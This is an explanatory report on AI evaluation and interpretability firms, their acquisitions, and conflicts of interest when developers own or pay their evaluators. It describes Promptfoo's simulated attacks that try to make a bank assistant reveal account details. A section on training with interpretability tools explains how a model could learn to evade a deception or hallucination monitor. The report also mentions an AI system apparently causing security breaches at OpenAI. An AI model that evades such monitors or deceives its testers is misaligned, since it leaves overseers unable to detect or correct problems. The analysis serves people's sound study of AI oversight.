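Promptfoo makes software for testing AI applications. Its founder, Ian Webster, led a team building AI products at Discord, a messaging service with about 200 million users, and found that existing security tools could not test those products properly. He began writing his own tool in his spare time and released it as open source, so anyone may inspect and reuse the code. He later started a company with Michael D'Angelo, a former engineering executive at the identity-checking firm Smile Identity.

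A user of Promptfoo's software writes questions, the expected answers and the rules for marking them. The software can then run the same tests on several models and compare the results, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. It can also imitate an attacker. For example, a bank might use it to try to trick the bank's customer-service assistant into revealing account details. If an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and tries a more refined version.

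Promptfoo raised $5 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and individual investors, including Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke. Insight Partners led a further $18.4 million round in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. At that time, Promptfoo said that more than 125,000 developers used its open-source tool and over 30 Fortune 500 companies used the commercial version. The company had just over 20 employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

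On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. OpenAI (2026) described Promptfoo's tools as "trusted by over 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies", which is more than 125 companies. That count is much higher than Promptfoo's earlier figure, perhaps because it includes companies that use only the free version.

OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and managing AI agents, and promised to continue developing the open-source project. It also promised to keep the existing licence and support current customers, according to The Next Web. These promises mattered to OpenAI's competitors too, because Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

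The public releases so far are consistent with the promise. Six months after the announcement, the free tool still supported models that compete with OpenAI's. *Promptfoo*, a Russian guide from September 2026 on electrikman.ru, describes version 0.123.1, which updated support for Ollama, a program that runs openly published models on a user's own computer. The guide's examples test Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

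A new release is weak evidence about the quality of that support. OpenAI could keep the free version working while adding its best new attacks only to Frontier. It could also take two months to fix problems with a competitor's models but two days to fix problems with its own. Anyone can check this by comparing the public project before and after the purchase, looking at which features appear first in the commercial product, how long each repair takes, and how often the maintainers accept changes from outside contributors. The project had at least 248 contributors at the time of the sale.

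The licence gives users some protection if OpenAI loses interest, because they can copy the existing code and continue it as a separate project, known as a fork. But a fork needs people to maintain it, and the engineers who know the code best now work for OpenAI. Attack tests also go out of date quickly, because developers train new models to resist known tricks. Without updates, a free copy from 2026 might find few weaknesses in a model released two years later.

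### Products that closed and products with an uncertain future

Vercept built a tool that let AI carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs. Its first investor was the AI2 Incubator in Seattle, which began as part of the nonprofit research group where the founders had worked. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude's computer use features* (2026), Vercept later raised more than $50 million from backers including Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind. Anthropic bought the company in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to expand the capabilities of AI computer use* reported that Vercept's product would shut down within weeks so that the team could improve Claude's ability to use computers.

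The closure of Stainless affects competitors more directly. Its software writes the libraries that let programmers connect their own products to an online service. OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare all used it, and they can keep and modify the libraries they already have. But Anthropic, which bought Stainless, is closing the tool that generated them, so these companies have to find another supplier or build a replacement, as Inc. Russia reported. Anthropic may simply have wanted the technology and the team.

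Opaque Systems makes software that lets a company use AI on sensitive data without exposing it. The software relies on confidential computing, in which special features of a chip keep data encrypted in memory so that even the person running the computer can't read it. The chip can also issue a signed record of which program ran. If an evaluator tested one version of a model, such a record could help customers check that the developer was still using that version.

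Opaque began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later moved into verifying the behaviour of AI agents. In February 2026 it raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million. OPAQUE (2026) named Intel Capital, Intel's venture arm, among the investors, and listed Anthropic only as a company that had adopted or endorsed the technology. A press release carried by City AM listed Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic bought Opaque in October, making it another start-up acquired by a company other than its corporate investor.

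Neither Anthropic nor Opaque has announced whether existing customers will keep the product. Dumitrescu's *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that other organisations can continue to use its open-source projects for checking AI agents. Not everyone who created the technology joined Anthropic. Co-founder Raluca Ada Popa now leads security for Gemini at Google DeepMind, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica*.

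Customers who use such software to check Anthropic's own systems now depend on Anthropic for updates. The signed record still comes from the chip, so owning the software does not let Anthropic change the record at will. But Anthropic can decide what the software records and which competing systems it supports. An independent group could reduce this risk by publishing the record format and maintaining a separate program to read the records.

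### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of AI models. Researchers use it to download models, share test data and publish tools, and much outside interpretability work starts from models available there. By September 2026 it hosted more than three million models and had 18 million users. If a new owner restricted access or favoured some models over others, it would affect many more people than the paying customers.

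Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, became a shareholder in Hugging Face in 2023, when it joined a $235 million funding round that also included Google, Amazon and competing chipmakers AMD and Intel. Hugging Face was then worth $4.5 billion. In 2025 Hugging Face turned down another $500 million from Nvidia, which would have bought roughly 7% of the company at a valuation of $7 billion. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

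Nvidia and Hugging Face announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face outright. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion, including about $1 billion in shares meant to retain employees, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The remaining $11.9 billion is more than two and a half times Hugging Face's value in 2023. Hugging Face hopes to grow from 18 million users to 100 million.

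Nvidia was an early investor in Hugging Face and later bought it, but the case only loosely fits the idea that companies invest as a trial before an acquisition. Nvidia was one of several corporate shareholders, and the founders had refused its money a year earlier, which suggests they did not want a quick sale to Nvidia. Nvidia might also have bought Hugging Face without first owning shares, since it had already contributed more than 500 models to the site and knew it well.

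Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would continue to support every model builder and competing chips, and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's. Some online commentators replied that Nvidia could still favor its own chips by making models run fastest on them. This would be hard to detect. If engineers spend 100 hours preparing a popular model for Nvidia chips and ten hours preparing it for AMD chips, AMD users still have full access to the model, but it runs more slowly.

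Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages computing for AI, gives some reason to believe the promise. The software worked only with Nvidia chips, but when the $700 million sale closed, Run:ai said it would publish the code so that others could extend it to different hardware, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia's $700 Million Buyout of Run:ai Gets EU Approval, Deal Finalized* reported. This plan left competitors to do much of the work of adapting it. Nvidia also bought SchedMD in December 2025, which worried specialists who use its open-source software to run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too.

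In late October 2026, Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition, and whether it would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also examined the SchedMD purchase as part of a wider investigation of Nvidia. Such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to any action.

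Huang's resignation in November made the promises less certain. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI whoever led Nvidia. Colette Kress is now Nvidia's interim chief executive, and the companies still expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Unless the sale contract or a regulator makes Huang's promises binding, whether they are kept may depend on people who didn't make them.

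The buyer's competitors could also choose to leave. After SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026 because it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. AMD might likewise stop sharing early technical details with Hugging Face for fear that Nvidia would see them. Hugging Face would then support AMD's chips less well, even if Nvidia kept all its promises.

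### What founders and users gain

Of the 17,407 start-ups whose outcomes Wang lists, 7,135 were acquired and 1,756 went public, so acquisitions made up about 80% of successful exits. If the largest technology companies couldn't buy start-ups, investors would expect lower returns and would probably fund fewer of them. A researcher might not leave a secure job to build a testing tool if nobody was likely to buy the company later.

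Large acquirers can also bring safety tools to more people. A free tool mostly reaches developers who already know they need it. OpenAI's early Frontier customers include Uber and the insurer State Farm, and if the platform includes tests for data leaks, a customer can run them without finding and paying a separate supplier.

Joining a developer also gives researchers access to models that outsiders can't study. An independent team might get two weeks with a new model before its release. Employees can follow the same model for months, examine its internal computations, and ask its creators to change its training. They may find more problems and see more of them fixed, but the developer decides what they can publish.

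An acquisition mainly benefits the buyer's own models. Suppose an independent testing company has 20 specialists and divides their time equally among four developers. If one developer buys the company and assigns the whole team to its own models, it gets 20 specialists instead of five, and the other three developers get none. The total amount of safety testing stays the same, but the other three developers' models are less well tested unless those developers can hire replacements.

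## Goodfire and the funding of interpretability research

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, took a small investment from Anthropic in 2025. The next year it reportedly discussed a sale to OpenAI, stayed independent, and then agreed to send its researchers to work inside OpenAI. Goodfire has announced its funding and research plans as it went along, so outsiders can check which came first, though one company is too small a sample to generalize from.

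### Three funding rounds

Goodfire has announced three rounds, worth $207 million in total.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Tie to a corporate investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (seed) | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Not announced | Menlo invested through the Anthology Fund |
| April 2025 (Series A) | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Not announced | Anthropic bought shares directly |
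| February 2026 (Series B) | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion | Salesforce Ventures joined |

According to Deng's *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (2024), the seed investors also included South Park Commons, Work-Bench and Juniper Ventures. Goodfire was connected to Anthropic through the Anthology Fund eight months before Anthropic bought any Goodfire shares. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. It can still sell shares, and its owners can still sell the company.

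Goodfire's 2025 round was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, citing the US business publication The Information, reports that Anthropic invested $1 million, which is 2% of the $50 million round. Anthropic's share of the company was smaller because the new investors together bought only part of Goodfire. If they bought 20%, for example, Anthropic got 0.4%.

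Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire gives it little reason to care about the profit. A month earlier, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion, partly to deepen its own interpretability research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a scientific reason for the investment, calling this kind of research "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable. This is good evidence that Anthropic selected a company in a field it already believed in. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic made the research possible, because other investors supplied the remaining $49 million, though Anthropic's name may have helped Goodfire more than its money did.

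Menlo partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board with the 2025 round. Anthropic is not known to have a board or observer seat. However, Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so one of Goodfire's directors works for a firm that would lose money if Anthropic did badly.

B Capital, which led the 2026 round, also took part in the previous one. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) has the wrong amount in its headline but gives the correct $150 million in its text. It does not name Anthropic as an investor, though its list ends with "and others". If Anthropic did not invest, and the $1.25 billion valuation included the new money, Anthropic's 0.4% stake would have shrunk to about 0.35%. Salesforce Ventures, the venture arm of the software company Salesforce, is closer to an ordinary corporate investor than Anthropic is, but it has attracted much less attention because Salesforce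 is not a frontier developer.

### From debugging models to designing them

When Goodfire raised its seed round, it planned to sell debugging tools. A company whose chatbot kept giving bad answers would use them to see what was happening inside the model and adjust it. Deng suggested that this could replace some expensive retraining and trial-and-error rewriting of instructions.

One way to do this is to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then strengthen or weaken it while the model is running. In simplified form:

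new activity = old activity + strength × pattern

If a pattern becomes active whenever a model flatters its user, setting that pattern to a negative strength should make the model flatter less, without retraining. Finding the pattern is harder. Goodfire's researchers helped develop sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that convert a model's tangled internal activity into a short list of active patterns, which people can then examine and try to name.

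By April 2025 Goodfire had turned these methods into a platform called Ember, which it intended to work with any model. It was already working with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It said the new money would support research and Ember, and it planned joint projects with frontier developers. Goodfire and the testing company Haize Labs also worked on using Goodfire's methods to look for weaknesses in models.

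In February 2026 Goodfire described its work as scientific discovery and model design. For scientific discovery, it studies models that may have learned things about nature that people don't know. For example, it examined a model built by Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's. It has also worked with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, on models of the human genome. Patients and drug companies could benefit from such work even if no frontier developer bought Goodfire's tools.

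Goodfire had started by helping customers inspect and adjust finished models. It now wanted to influence what models learn in the first place, which is a larger change for AI safety. SVDaily reports that the company had developed ways to retrain a model by targeting specific parts of its internal workings, and that one application reduced hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact.

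### The dispute over training with interpretability tools

Supporters of this approach want to correct the causes of bad behaviour inside the model. In ordinary training, a developer rewards a model for good answers but can't see how the model arrived at them. A model that has learned to sound confident may get the same reward as one that has learned the facts. If a tool can detect guessing from the model's internal activity, the developer can penalise the guessing itself. Yan-David Erlich, a partner at B Capital, similarly said Goodfire was making it possible to steer what models learn.

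Critics worry that the model will learn to defeat the tool. Training reinforces any change that raises the reward, whether or not the model intends it. The model would avoid a penalty for guessing if it stopped guessing, but also if its internal activity changed so that the tool no longer detected its guesses.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and the tool catches 90 of the false ones. The developer then trains the model to avoid being caught.

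| Outcome (illustrative) | False answers | Caught by the tool | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After training, if the model has improved | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| After training, if the model evades the tool | 80 | 5 | 75 |

The tool catches five false answers in both of the later cases, so the developer can't use it to tell the cases apart. In the second case, the developer would have a slightly better model but would have lost most of its ability to detect the remaining problems.

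The developer could keep a second tool out of training and use it only for testing. This works if the two tools rely on different patterns, since a change that hides a guess from one may otherwise hide it from the other. The second tool also loses its value if researchers keep adjusting the training until the second tool shows a good result, because they are then indirectly training the model against it.

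This risk is more serious when nobody can check the behaviour in another way. Hallucinations are a fairly safe place to start, because a person can look up whether an answer is true. Deception is harder to check, because a model that conceals a goal may still give accurate answers, and its internal activity may be the only evidence. Critics have the most reason to object in this case, since training could destroy the one tool that might have found the problem.

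Goodfire has acknowledged the risk. In an online discussion of its plans, a representative committed the company not to work on self-improving superintelligence. The representative also said they would endorse using such a technique in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. A critic welcomed this but asked how it fitted with selling to the leading developers, several of which openly aim to build AI that improves itself. The question was fair, because a company that promises not to build such systems can still help others build them, and the largest buyers of training tools are the companies that train the largest models.

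### Did an investor choose this direction?

There is no public evidence that any investor caused Goodfire to use interpretability in training, and the order of events gives some reason to doubt it. Goodfire was already promising to edit models' behaviour in August 2024, before Anthropic invested directly, and its work on DNA models began before it announced the 2025 round. It developed its retraining methods before it announced the 2026 round, so the money from that round can't have paid for them.

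Menlo is harder to rule out as an influence because it had been an investor since the seed round. Das could have encouraged the change from his board seat, and outsiders have no way of knowing whether he did. But the change also has ordinary explanations. Customers may pay more for improvements to a model than for a report on its flaws. The company's methods had improved, and it had hired people who wanted to apply them to larger problems. Another interpretability company with no connection to a frontier developer might well have made the same decision.

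Goodfire built tools for any model, and Menlo's own announcement praised Goodfire's work on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If Anthropic had redirected the research for its own benefit, Goodfire would probably have favoured Claude or avoided helping Anthropic's competitors. Goodfire's later agreement with OpenAI is even harder to reconcile with control by Anthropic. Anthropic may still have had a weaker influence, for instance if Goodfire avoided subjects that Anthropic's own interpretability team was studying, but nobody has shown that it did.

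People also carry ideas between these organisations without any investment. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded the equivalent team at DeepMind. In such a small field, a developer may hear about new methods from former colleagues long before it reads a report to investors, so it is difficult to separate the private access it gets from owning shares from what it learns through friendships.

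### OpenAI's offer

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家's summary of the report adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working with it commercially in some other way. The price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The account comes from unnamed sources.

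The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's leaders reportedly thought the company might be worth more in the long term if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. This makes commercial sense because Anthropic and Google would probably not let Goodfire's staff examine their private models if OpenAI owned it, so the company would lose many of its possible customers on the day of the sale. Goodfire's owners would still be taking a large risk by refusing. If they thought the company would either grow to $20 billion or become worthless, they would need more than a one in four chance of success to do better, on average, than a guaranteed $5 billion.

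Absorption was therefore a real possibility, but the possible buyer was a competitor of the corporate investor, as with Cursor.

Anthropic had little money at stake, because its 0.35% of Goodfire would have brought it about $17.5 million in a $5 billion sale. It had more to lose from a rival owning the technology. No public evidence suggests that it could have blocked the sale or tried to.

Menlo could have lost money overall from the sale because it also held a $20 billion stake in Anthropic. If it owned 15% of Goodfire, a figure chosen only for illustration, its stake would have risen from about $190 million at the February valuation to $750 million in the sale, a gain of about $560 million. A 2.8% fall in the value of its Anthropic stake would have cancelled that gain. If Menlo thought the purchase would help OpenAI overtake Anthropic, it could have preferred to refuse a price that was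 good for Goodfire's other shareholders. Das would have had a duty to those shareholders as a director. No report suggests that he or Menlo opposed the sale.

### Neurons, enthusiasm and price

Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had argued that the internals of AI models are much easier to understand than most specialists believed. If he is right, Goodfire's technology could be worth far more than its current sales suggest.

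Neurons are the small units inside a model that become more or less active as it works. Many researchers had concluded that models save space by using the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who helped propose this idea, now thinks researchers misread the evidence. A well-known neuron in an older image model seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but he says it responds to a V shape found in both. In an early examination of Qwen3-32B, an openly published model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

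Reactions divided partly by employer and speciality. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and a colleague who posts as "roon" thought it could become a major moment in science. Evžen Wybitul wrote that the most excited posts came from OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers mostly thought the work was fine. The commentator thezvi called it a solid contribution but said that going from 1.7% to 90% of neurons was not a like-for-like comparison.

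Public praise from a possible buyer's staff is a poor substitute for scientific review, especially when some of them know the researcher personally. It also isn't evidence of a hidden motive, because a buyer who wants a low price has reason to keep quiet about how good the target's research is, and the employees who praised the paper may not have known about the talks. The more likely problem is that executives might offer $5 billion for a company partly because their colleagues admire its research, and outsiders might then treat the offer as proof that the research is right.

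Anyone can test Cammarata's claim without relying on people at OpenAI or Goodfire, because Qwen3-32B is publicly available. An outside group could pick 100 neurons at random and use Goodfire's description of each one to predict which new texts will activate it. A description that is too broad, such as "words that express a feeling", will seem to explain all of the neuron's past activations but will predict new ones badly. A high success rate would be much better evidence for the claim than Goodfire's valuation.

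### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of four outside groups working on its premises in a programme it calls embedded assessments. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four groups as independent assessors.

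Goodfire said in its announcement that it would have "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems". IT之家 reports that this includes signals from inside models during training, along with related technical resources. The companies call the work "model forensics". They aim to examine a model's internal computations for known risks and unusual behaviour that OpenAI's existing monitoring may have missed.

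OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, which they will use to make its models safer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work continues. OpenAI can remove confidential information from assessors' findings before publication, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

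Some observers doubted that this counts as an independent assessment. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, but welcomed the extra help with interpretability. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and questioned what "deep access" meant. The criticism is reasonable, because a company that helps fix a model is not well placed to tell the public whether the model is safe. If Goodfire spent three months improving a training run and then found the result was still dangerous, it would be reporting partly on its own failure.

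The agreement gives OpenAI more private access than Anthropic is known to have received for its shares. An investor with a 0.4% stake and no board seat might get yearly accounts. OpenAI owns no part of Goodfire, but it will get findings about its own models before anyone else does and can talk to the researchers every day. Anyone who looked only at the list of shareholders would conclude that Anthropic was the developer with influence over Goodfire.

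The work also makes the dispute over training a practical one. If Goodfire's tools only monitor a training run, the model gets no reward for evading them. If OpenAI's researchers read a report, change the training data and start again, there is some pressure to evade the tools, but it acts only a few times. If the tools' results feed directly into the reward, that pressure acts at every step of training. Monitoring, debugging and improving alignment could involve any of these uses, so how OpenAI uses the findings will matter as much as the findings themselves. Goodfire could make that use easier to judge by publishing which tools it kept out of training.

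### A nonprofit in the same building

Transluce, another of the four groups, also studies how AI models behave and builds tools for doing so. It is a nonprofit, so no corporate investor can own part of it. It set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | For-profit company with outside shareholders | Nonprofit without shareholders |
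| Task at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs, improve alignment | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Length | No end date reported | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| What it will publish | Some findings as the work continues | A report that excludes results on internal-only models |
| Payment from OpenAI | Terms not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

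Transluce's staff will be able to test a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see the models' written reasoning before OpenAI edits or summarises it, along with selected evaluations and records of earlier tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers of its report will at least know what is missing.

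Transluce has no shareholders, but OpenAI still controls its access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to remove confidential material from the report. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, so the public report could not reveal, for example, that such a model had deceived its testers. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives Transluce a way to raise a serious problem with people above the managers it works with.

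Transluce and Goodfire have different tasks, so ownership may not explain the differences in their terms. Transluce is checking OpenAI's tests, which naturally leads to a public report, while Goodfire is helping to improve training. A better comparison would give both groups the same job. For example, OpenAI could give each of them the same ten saved copies of a model and ask which ones had learned to deceive. If the nonprofit published its own mistakes and OpenAI's, and the company published only its successes, ownership would be a more convincing explanation.

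Ownership clearly affects what OpenAI could buy. It could hire individual researchers from Transluce, but it could not offer $5 billion to shareholders, because Transluce has none. Goodfire refused such an offer once, but its investors put in $207 million and will eventually want their money back, so they may have to consider another.

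## Conflicts of interest when AI developers own or pay their evaluators

A developer's shares in an evaluator are one of several ties that could bias the evaluator, and often not the strongest. If a developer owns 2% of an evaluation company worth $50 million and pays it $3 million a year for tests, the shares are worth $1 million, a third of one year's fees. The developer could also withdraw access to its private models, ending the company's work on them, even if it owned no shares.

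### Five conflicts and the direction of bias

An evaluator can mislead readers without writing anything false, for example by choosing easier questions, stopping tests after the first clean result, or describing a failure as rare.

| Conflict | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| The evaluator tests its investor | Too favourable to the investor |
| The evaluator tests its investor's rival | Too harsh on the rival, with a risk that the rival's secrets reach the investor |
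| The evaluator tests a company that may buy it | Too favourable in public, more candid in private |
| The evaluator depends on a developer for fees or model access | Too favourable, with fewer tests that the developer would dislike |
| The evaluator's staff or a developer's executives hold personal stakes | Favourable to the company in which they hold the stake |

An evaluator's financial ties can give it conflicting incentives. A start-up may judge its investor too harshly to prove its independence. If it tests the investor's rival, a bad result could help the investor win customers, but the rival usually pays the start-up too. Leaks of the rival's confidential information to the investor may then be a greater danger than unfair scores.

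In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's models. Both had an obvious motive to be harsh, but the models were already public, so outsiders could check many of the results, and each company knew that the other would publish findings about its models in return. Neither constraint applies when a start-up privately tests an unreleased model for its investor's rival.

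Founders who hope to sell their company have a reason not to embarrass the likely buyer in public. But they also want to show the buyer they can find serious flaws, so they may report those flaws fully in private. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, for instance, took place while OpenAI was trying to understand its own security breaches.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out direct payment for favourable results, but an assessor may still worry that an unfavourable result will lose it future contracts. Fees can also give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate risks. A company that sells tests for biological risks gains if customers think those risks are growing, even if it is lenient on each customer's own model.

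Personal stakes are easy to miss because they don't appear in a company's list of corporate investors. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally invested in Apex Security, an AI security start-up that the cybersecurity firm Tenable agreed to buy in 2025. If OpenAI had hired Apex, he could have profited from the contract. Evaluators' staff can have similar interests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. He gave up his shares in 2024 after critics objected that he was also backing a California AI safety bill that might have increased demand for such tests.

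A biased evaluation can also reach people who did not buy it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, lists academics, think tanks and private regulators among the intermediaries through which companies can influence government. In ten of the paper's 17 interviews, policy experts named influence over academics as one of these channels. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy.

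### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI hires people to write and label training examples, which it sells to AI developers. It also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models on its own tests. In January 2025, Scale and the Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Scale had a conflict of interest before Meta invested, because it sold training data to companies whose models it ranked.

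In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence group but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale was then ranking its largest shareholder's models while one of its own directors was in charge of building them.

Within days of Meta's investment, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to stop working with Scale. Google was Scale's largest customer and had expected to pay it about $200 million for data that year. The same sources said Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, but it had begun to do so months earlier, so Meta's investment can't explain that decision. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Droege said the company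 had expanded its data business too quickly.

The customers' main concern was secrecy. If a developer orders 10,000 worked examples of legal reasoning, its supplier can guess what the next model is meant to do. Scale promised to remain independent and protect customers' data, and no customer has publicly shown that Scale broke that promise. Google reportedly made plans to leave almost immediately after the deal, before Scale had much opportunity to behave differently. Google's decision is good evidence that the deal damaged trust, but not that Scale leaked secrets or favoured Meta's models.

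AI developers have continued to use Scale's public benchmarks. In September 2025 Scale released SWE-Bench Pro, which has 1,865 software engineering problems, 731 of them public. OpenAI reported a score on the public problems when it launched GPT-5.2 that December, although it had stopped buying Scale's data. Google reported a score on Humanity's Last Exam for Gemini 3. A developer that no longer trusts Scale with its plans can still use questions that anyone can inspect. Leaderboards with private questions require more trust, because outsiders can't check whether the questions suit one company's models.

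Researchers could look for bias by comparing how Meta's models rank on Scale's private tests and on similar tests from other organisations, before and after Meta invested in Scale in June 2025. For example, if Meta's best model ranked fifth on both before the deal, and later models ranked second on Scale's tests but still fifth elsewhere, outsiders would have reason to be suspicious, although Meta might have worked harder on the skills that Scale measures. There is no public evidence of such a shift.

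### FrontierMath, a similar conflict without shares

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which can take specialists hours or days to solve. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

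OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's support that same day in a revision of its paper, about six weeks after the original release. Many readers learned of the support only in January 2025, when an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. Some contributors hadn't known either. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the contributing mathematicians had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have privileged access to the problems.

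Epoch then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had both the questions and the solutions. Epoch was preparing another 50 problems and would keep those solutions to itself. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

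OpenAI could have gained an unfair advantage over competitors that didn't have the problems, even without training on them. Its researchers could have used the problems to choose between two versions of a model or to see which areas of mathematics needed more work.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it measured a score of about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test in December. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the public o3 was not the same model that OpenAI had tested. The gap is a good reason to distrust comparisons between a developer's own scores and independent ones, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

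A better test compares results on problems that OpenAI had with results on problems it did not have. When Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also paid for, it withheld 20 of the 48 private problems from OpenAI. In early 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved ten of the 20 withheld problems (50%) but only five of the 28 that OpenAI had (18%). If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, one would expect the model to do better on those. The sample is small and the withheld problems may have been easier, but the result is evidence against cheating.

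Epoch now discloses OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark's results. Holding back some problems was probably more useful, because it lets outsiders check for bias instead of relying on a promise. Readers of the disclosure know to be careful, but they cannot tell from it how far a score might be wrong.

### Irregular and the failed test environments

Irregular tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well their safeguards resist misuse. It tested o3 under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, according to OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also used its services. In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures.

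No public record shows that a frontier developer owns shares in Irregular, but Irregular is indirectly tied to OpenAI and Anthropic through Sequoia, which has invested in all three. Sequoia's position resembles Menlo's in the Goodfire case, but there is no evidence that Sequoia has tried to influence Irregular's tests.

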